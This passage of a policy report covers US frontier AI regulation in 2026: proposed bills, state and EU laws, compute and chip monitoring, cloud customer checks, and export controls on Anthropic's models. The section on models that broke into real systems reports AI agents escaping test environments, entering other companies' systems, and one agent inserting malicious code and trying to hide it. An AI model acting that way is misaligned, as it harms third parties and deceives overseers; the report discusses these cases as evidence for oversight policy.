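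The Force may leave more to the companies. Clayton might let them set up their own body to write safety standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Some important developers did not sign the accord, including Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model on 1 December. No Chinese company signed it either.

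### Models that broke into real systems

The events of the summer turned outside testing from a specialist's proposal into a common demand. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four more cases between 30 July and 9 September. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

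MacCarthy describes further cases. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into an open-source repository, and tried to hide what it had done when someone noticed. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, but didn't enter anyone else's systems. The Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

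These cases weaken the argument that companies can be left to test their own models. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, about four weeks after it started selling access to Muse Spark 1.1. During that time, customers were using the model without knowing what it had done. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents involving unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent audits because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

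But the same cases show that outside testing can go wrong. The testing firm Irregular, not Meta, made the mistake that let Muse Spark reach the internet. More testers would mean more places where a dangerous model runs with its safeguards off, so a law requiring testing would also have to set security standards for testers.

Several of these models did their damage before the public could use them, so a check just before release would have come too late. To prevent such incidents, somebody has to examine a model before its developer gives it tools and an internet connection, even for internal use.

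### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier models were before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
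|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against government standards, before internal use too |
| Who can block | The government | The government | The commerce secretary |

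Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to set uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws. Their version included audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

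A summary of the July bill from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes the original training and any later "substantial modification". The bill text (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

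Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this requirement as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A law would at least give companies a published procedure.

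Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and require a specified amount of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

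The emergency power would apply almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, or until July 2028 if Trump signed it in January 2027. Open models trail closed ones by only months at hacking, so they would probably have passed today's best closed models at it long before then.

### What the bills would mean for open-weight developers

All three bills would affect an open release more than a closed one, even where the same wording applies to both, because nobody can take back published weights. A cautious official would therefore want stronger evidence before approving an open release, and under the MONITOR Act could withhold approval. The revised FRONTIER Act would make a blocked release less likely because it has no binding federal standards that a model could fail, but the government could still block a model it considered dangerous.

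Some of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would be difficult for an open-weight developer to meet. The developer could maintain human oversight of the copies on its own servers, but not of copies that other people had downloaded. The act could still work if regulators applied such requirements only to what the developer controls. Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals often assume one company makes a product and controls its distribution. In recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out such mistakes and persuaded legislators to change the bills, though this took legal and technical expertise that few open-source developers have.

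Liability is the hardest part. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an open model to manage its servers, accidentally damages the model's safety training, and the resulting agent breaks into a supplier's network. If the original developer has to pay, it is held responsible for work it never saw and may stop publishing weights. If only the start-up has to pay, it may not have the money to compensate the supplier. The case is different if a criminal deliberately uses the model to break in, because the criminal intended the action. Whether the developer would be liable in any of these cases depends on how the final text defines "unintended" and whether a modified copy still counts as the developer's model.

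Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a company that substantially modified an open model might have become a frontier developer itself if the original model took more than 10^26 operations to train, because that training counted towards the total. The heavier duties depended on spending, however, so most small companies would have avoided them.

### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

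California's legislature had tried to answer the liability question in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks, take reasonable precautions and submit to outside audits, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would have remained responsible for modified versions of their models unless someone else spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, in which case that person would have become responsible. The rule was clear, but it could have made a company responsible for thousands of cheap modifications by strangers, and many supporters of open models opposed it.

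Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers choose their own precautions, but they must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to manage the risks while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) is more critical and reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill, which lost its liability provisions.

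New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements. An open-weight developer can easily obey these laws, because it can publish a framework and report incidents without controlling what happens to the weights. For the same reason, the laws wouldn't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model after honestly describing the danger.

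In 2026 some members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, would have suspended state rules on model development for three years and offered voluntary federal testing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A Senate draft in September combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, the three leading bills no longer included an override, so a developer might have to satisfy both federal and state regulators.

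The European Union doesn't require approval before release either, but it has much stronger powers afterwards. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself or through outside experts, and make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

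These powers suit closed models best, because an order to withdraw a model can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### Delay, cost, secrecy and favouritism

Companies object most to delay. A 90-day review would use up almost all of the 93-day lead that Raschka calculated for Fable 5.1, and a 30-day review about a third. Delay can also hurt defenders who need the new model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

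The delays have been short so far. OpenAI waited 12 days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Selected defenders also get early access, so the time isn't entirely wasted. A larger danger is that reviews will get slower as the number of models grows. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that required testing is only effective if CAISI has the staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI can't keep up, it has to let models through untested or make companies wait.

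Tests and audits cost small firms proportionately more, and large firms may welcome that. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September the company asked Congress for common testing rules, incident reporting and an evaluation of every model's alignment before deployment. Stanciuc (2026) writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

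The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Rep. Obernolte's office said the July FRONTIER Act did this by tying its requirements to large investments in AI research. This protects small developers, but it also exempts some capable models. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about one twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models that worry security officials will fall below any fixed threshold. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by measuring what a model can do, but then a small developer can't be sure whether the rules apply until someone has tested its model.

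Private auditors could work for many companies at once and would need less public money than government testers, but they depend on the companies that hire them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. However, government testers would not be independent of the president, which creates the danger of favouritism.

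Under the current system, officials help choose which organisations get a powerful model first. They can also approve one company's model while a competitor's waits, and outsiders can't check whether the two met the same standard. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure of any such decision, let companies challenge it in court, and possibly give itself the power to overturn the decision. Disclosure would probably be the most effective of these measures against ordinary favouritism, because a court can't compare two decisions if the government keeps the reasons for both secret.

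## Monitoring computing power and users

A government can test a model before release only if it knows the model exists. Officials who don't want to rely on developers to report their models usually monitor computing power, or compute, because a large training run is hard to hide.

### Why officials count compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why computing power is a practical means of overseeing AI. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Chips and arithmetic operations are also easy to count. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in making the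 chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips.

Sastry and colleagues think these properties could let governments know who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. A government can do the first without the second, for example by keeping a register of large training runs but not deciding who may start one.

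Smaller amounts of computing power are harder to monitor. A data centre with 100,000 chips is visible in satellite pictures and electricity contracts, but sixteen chips in an office cupboard are not.

### Estimating a training run

Regulators can estimate the compute behind a model from two numbers, its weights (N) and the tokens of text it learned from (D):

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training. Predicting the next token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations.

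Take a model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the model is "dense", meaning that it uses every weight for every token, the estimate is:

6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

This is just under the threshold of 10^26 in Biden's order and the July FRONTIER Act, and nine times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The same model would also exceed the American threshold if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens.

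Most of the largest open models use only some of their weights for each token, so N counts only those weights. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is close to the usual figure for R1 of about 4 × 10^24.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in the world, uses only about 104 billion weights at a time. If Moonshot had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the run would have taken about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would have required about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot may have used well over 15 trillion, but the model could plausibly still fall below the American threshold.

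Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of a model's ability. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens written by a much stronger model takes about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly one two-thousandth of the American threshold. The smaller model can gain skills that took far more computation to develop in the stronger one, whose training isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes only about 4 × 10^18 operations, and that can be enough to remove its safeguards.

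The formula also leaves out some of the later training in which a model repeatedly practises tasks, and it excludes the compute used to run the finished model for longer to get better answers. A threshold is therefore a decent way to choose which developers to examine more closely, but a poor test of whether a particular model is dangerous.

### Chips: knowing where they are

American export rules restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, but smugglers have found ways around them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred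 thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a wide range that reflects limited knowledge of where chips go after the first sale.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

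One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, so it couldn't appear to be there.

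A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, since the network may just be congested. A smuggler who extracted the chip's key could also send replies from an ordinary computer in Singapore. An offline chip can't reply, so someone would still have to visit the data centres whose chips stop replying.

The check is among the least intrusive forms of monitoring because it shows the exporter or the government only roughly where a chip is, not what it is calculating. The exporter could share even less by reporting only whether the chip is in a permitted country. Buyers worry more about what else the manufacturer might build into the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. In December 2025 the company described location software that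 customers could choose to install. Making the check voluntary reassures honest buyers but also allows smugglers to decline it.

Checking a chip's location does not show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips pass every location check because they are in Malaysia.

### Cloud providers: knowing who rents

Banks have to verify their customers' identities to prevent money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. It would apply above a threshold that the government would adjust over time, so that ordinary customers could keep renting as before. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim point out that rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips,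 which can't be recalled, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time.

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal went further in one respect. It would have required American cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers, however little computing they bought, and record details such as their addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Providers can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have had to answer some questions too. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. This reporting requirement was based on Biden's now-revoked Executive Order 14110.

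Renting computing power had long been outside export controls. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over the internet wasn't an export. A company that couldn't legally buy a chip could therefore rent one abroad. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would extend the bureau's authority to remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

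The administration then acted through regulation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule aimed to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. By then the issue had become politically urgent. The Information has reported that ties between Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

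The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), became public on 16 November and took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

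The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "a lot" of computing power at more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) puts the H200 in a class below 21,000 TPP, so it would take at least 570 H200s to reach the threshold.

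With 16-bit numbers, a customer just below the limit of 12 million TPP could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Training rarely uses chips at full capacity, so suppose the customer gets 40% of that, or 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would take more than nine years, a run the size of R1's about five months, and the small distillation described above less than two days. The rule should therefore make it very hard for Chinese companies to train a frontier model on rented American chips without a licence, but it still allows a good deal of useful work below the frontier.

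Morrison Foerster notes that the rule counts "linked" data centres together, meaning those that share resources and workloads over a network as one system. This makes it harder to avoid the limit by renting a little in many places. A customer can still rent from several unconnected providers, but would struggle to train one large model that way.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see on an app. This exemption is harder to police because a customer can run a recommender and train a language model on the same chips in a single day. A provider that checks only names and ownership can't tell which the customer is doing, so it has to trust the customer or inspect what the customer is running.

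The rule's legal basis is also a little awkward, because it regulates the chips' destination but leaves most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's old view of renting in place. That may be why supporters of the House bill still want explicit authority over access. The politics behind the rule were unusual too. According to the bureau's own press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

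Since January 2026 the bureau has considered applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. The buyer must screen its remote customers, and the applicant must give the bureau a list of those based in or owned from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The US government may therefore know more about who rents some chips in China than about who rents similar ones in a country without these rules.

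Cloud monitoring intrudes more on privacy than checking a chip's location does. The provider learns who its customers are and who owns them, and its reports could reveal to competitors or officials which company is about to train a large model. But the provider doesn't need access to the customer's data, because it can estimate the operations in a run from the chips and hours it already bills for. A scheme like Egan and Heim's, with identity checks only for very large orders and no inspection of workloads, would affect very few customers. However, it couldn't enforce the recommender exemption.

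### Users: scanning, reporting and identity checks

The developer of a closed model can see much more than a cloud provider can, because requests and answers pass through the developer's servers. Automated classifiers check them for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to make a nerve agent, and can block an answer or flag the conversation for a person to read.

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company handles 100 million conversations a day and that in 100 of them someone is planning serious violence. A classifier that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 100,000 harmless conversations. Staff would have to read more than a thousand private conversations to find each real threat. A stricter classifier that wrongly flags one in 100,000 would flag only about 1,000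 harmless conversations, but it would probably miss more of the real plans.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to hurt others, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearing house, and OpenAI made about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025.

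The limits of the "imminent" test became clear in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June for content about violence and considered telling the police, but decided the case didn't meet its standard. It later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the case under its revised procedure. Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the attack. A lower standard for reporting will also send police to the homes of more people who were writing fiction or venting, and some users will stop confiding in a chatbot when they most need to talk to someone.

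Anthropic has mostly described cases of hacking. After the espionage campaign that used Claude, it warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The records behind such warnings can also be used for purposes unrelated to safety. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. Most of those users had no connection to the lawsuit.

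Companies also check identities before they allow some uses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to provide a government ID before using certain advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it added Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity do more security work with its models. These checks make mass misuse harder, though they might not stop a criminal with a stolen passport.

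Collections of identity documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, said that intruders who had broken into a contractor's system might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. A less risky design would have a separate organisation check the document and give the user a digital credential. The AI company would see only that the user is a vetted security researcher, and would never hold the passport. But if the researcher then attacked someone, investigators would need the issuer's help to identify the researcher.

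Companies can study general patterns of use without having analysts read individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details, and a program groups similar summaries. Clio discards groups that involve too few people, and another model gives each remaining group a title, so analysts see only broad patterns such as "help with job applications". Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam.

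Aggregate analysis works well for spam because spammers do the same thing many times. Security officials most want to find the person planning a single attack, but that person might belong to a group so small that Anthropic's Clio would discard it. Anthropic made an exception for safety work that lets a few authorised employees trace results back to accounts, so the privacy protection is weaker for enforcement than for research.

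### Checking an international agreement

The most ambitious use of compute monitoring would be to verify a treaty. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, as Scher and colleagues want, each would need evidence that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models or read its military data.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check which training runs a developer's chips were used for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, a short code that can't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared training run each fingerprint came from. They could then repeat short stretches of that run, on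 computers both sides trusted, to confirm that it produced the same fingerprints.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, there would be a 99% chance that a randomly chosen chip was not part of it. The chance that none of 300 random chips were part of it is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who checked 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the run used.

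The calculation assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the inspectors know about the data centre. A state could try to alter the chips, and millions of chips already in use were not designed for this kind of monitoring. Inspectors would not sample chips from a secret facility, so they would also need a reliable record of where chips went after leaving the factory. The location checks now used for American export policy could therefore later become part of a treaty.

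Hardware can in principle prove narrower facts too. For example, a chip could sign a statement that it had performed fewer than 10^24 operations on one model, without disclosing the model or its data. Such statements would suit a treaty limiting the size of training runs. They would be much less useful for enforcing a ban on training models to hack, because the number of operations doesn't depend on what the model is learning.

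### An open model on private hardware

All of these methods are hard to apply to an open-weight model running on someone's own machines. The 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would fit in the memory of ten H200 chips, though in practice an owner would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Together, the servers draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, less than many roadside chargers for electric cars. Even the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose might allow this, since an H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates no faster. Smaller models need much less hardware, and the larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single data-centre chip.

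Someone who has a model's weights and the hardware to run it does not need to rent computing power from a cloud provider, and the developer cannot see their requests. A location check would confirm that the chips were where they should be. Counting a chip's operations would show that it was in use, but not whether it was being misused or summarising patients' notes for a hospital. The authorities could look up who had bought sixteen chips, but many of the buyers would be universities and small companies.

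To find the one dangerous user among them, a government would need to know what the model was writing. It could search the premises of people who had downloaded a particular model, or require monitoring software on every powerful computer, a system that would resemble Bostrom's freedom tag. The software would have to read medical records, legal advice and unpublished research to find an attack plan, and criminals would try to remove it. Even if it stayed in place, it would have to distinguish criminals from the security professionals who ask for the same things.

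Officials can still watch for the later steps of a crime. Screening orders for synthetic DNA works whichever model the buyer used, and a hospital can detect an intruder on its own network. Police can also get a warrant to search one suspect's computer. These measures don't require general monitoring of private computers, but they may take effect only after the attacker has made substantial progress.

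Monitoring compute is therefore most useful before the weights are public, while the model is still in a large data centre that somebody can find. Even then, a government that has the information needs authority over the developer. If American officials learned that a Chinese company was renting thousands of chips in Malaysia, they could stop the supply. They would have much less influence over a training run on Chinese chips in China, and the developer could publish the resulting model for anyone in America to download.

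## Export controls and licences for AI models

American officials who learn of a dangerous model have few laws that let them restrict it. In June 2026 they used export control, which Cremean (2026) defines as federal regulation of goods, services, technology, information and money that cross the border. Congress passed the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

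### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations apply to "items", meaning physical goods, software and technology. Technology here means information, such as a blueprint, that somebody needs to develop, produce or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security lists sensitive items and gives each kind a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Most ordinary products don't need a licence.

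An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to China, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule applies to people on work visas but not to permanent residents.

The regulations don't apply to published technology or software, meaning anything that anyone can get and pass on. A bookshop can post a metallurgy textbook abroad without a licence, even though the book might help a foreign weapons maker. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the exemption to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

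Export controls barely reach open weights because the regulations exempt published material. A developer that posts a model on a public website has published it, so the regulations stop applying, and the developer doesn't need permission beforehand. The Commerce Department could try to amend the exemption. The government did that for encryption software in the 1990s, and people sued. Even a successful amendment would bind mainly American developers and wouldn't recall copies already downloaded.

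### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also put model weights on the control list for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries.

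The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open-source development uncontrolled. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a hospital in Brazil, but not to post them publicly.

The bureau exempted open models on the grounds that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time, partly because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer who was refused the closed model could download the open one. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have reduced the number of controlled models. The rule applied marginal risk consistently, but it would have let developers who published their weights determine how much the government could control.

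Most of the rule's requirements never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule has been formally repealed or is just not enforced. Either way, the bureau was not restricting access to any AI model when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a year later.

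### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. A foreign person is anyone who isn't an American citizen or permanent resident, a group that makes up more than 95% of the world's population. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

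Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce can send one without the public consultation that usually precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

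On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials trusted the people on the list more than any safeguard. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

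The government and Anthropic never agreed on why the export controls had been necessary. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account David Sacks gave for the government, in which the flaw was grave, Anthropic refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model, and export controls were a reluctant last resort. A senior official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

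A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagreed about whether Dario Amodei had been at a wellness retreat.

Anthropic tested the reported technique and said it let users do nothing they couldn't already do with weaker models on the market. The company also said CAISI, the government's testing body, had examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on Anthropic's account.

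Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained the decision more fully to a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not, as the press had reported, on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they didn't have to.

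He also told the committee that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order. The order's preview of new models is officially voluntary.

The government gained a lot from the episode. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

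### The protest, and Anthropic's objection

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. The letter had nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that Fable 5's protections had been so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day, and that defenders need AI to find flaws in old and new code before adversaries do. They recommended, among other things, democratic rule-making and transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix a problem (Defense One, 2026).

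Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstates the case, because other American models stayed available and some defenders of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 within two weeks. But companies now have a reason to let their next models do less security work.

Anthropic objected to the procedure. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. If Commerce had a technical standard that Fable 5 failed, the department hasn't published it, so competitors can't tell whether their own models would pass.

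Officials could reply that a dangerous model might cause harm before a fair process is finished. That risk justifies acting first, as courts allow with emergency orders, but officials should still have to explain their decision afterwards. Congress could write such a procedure into a licensing law like the proposed MONITOR Act.

### Whether using a model is an export

The order's legality depends on what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and any use of the running model.

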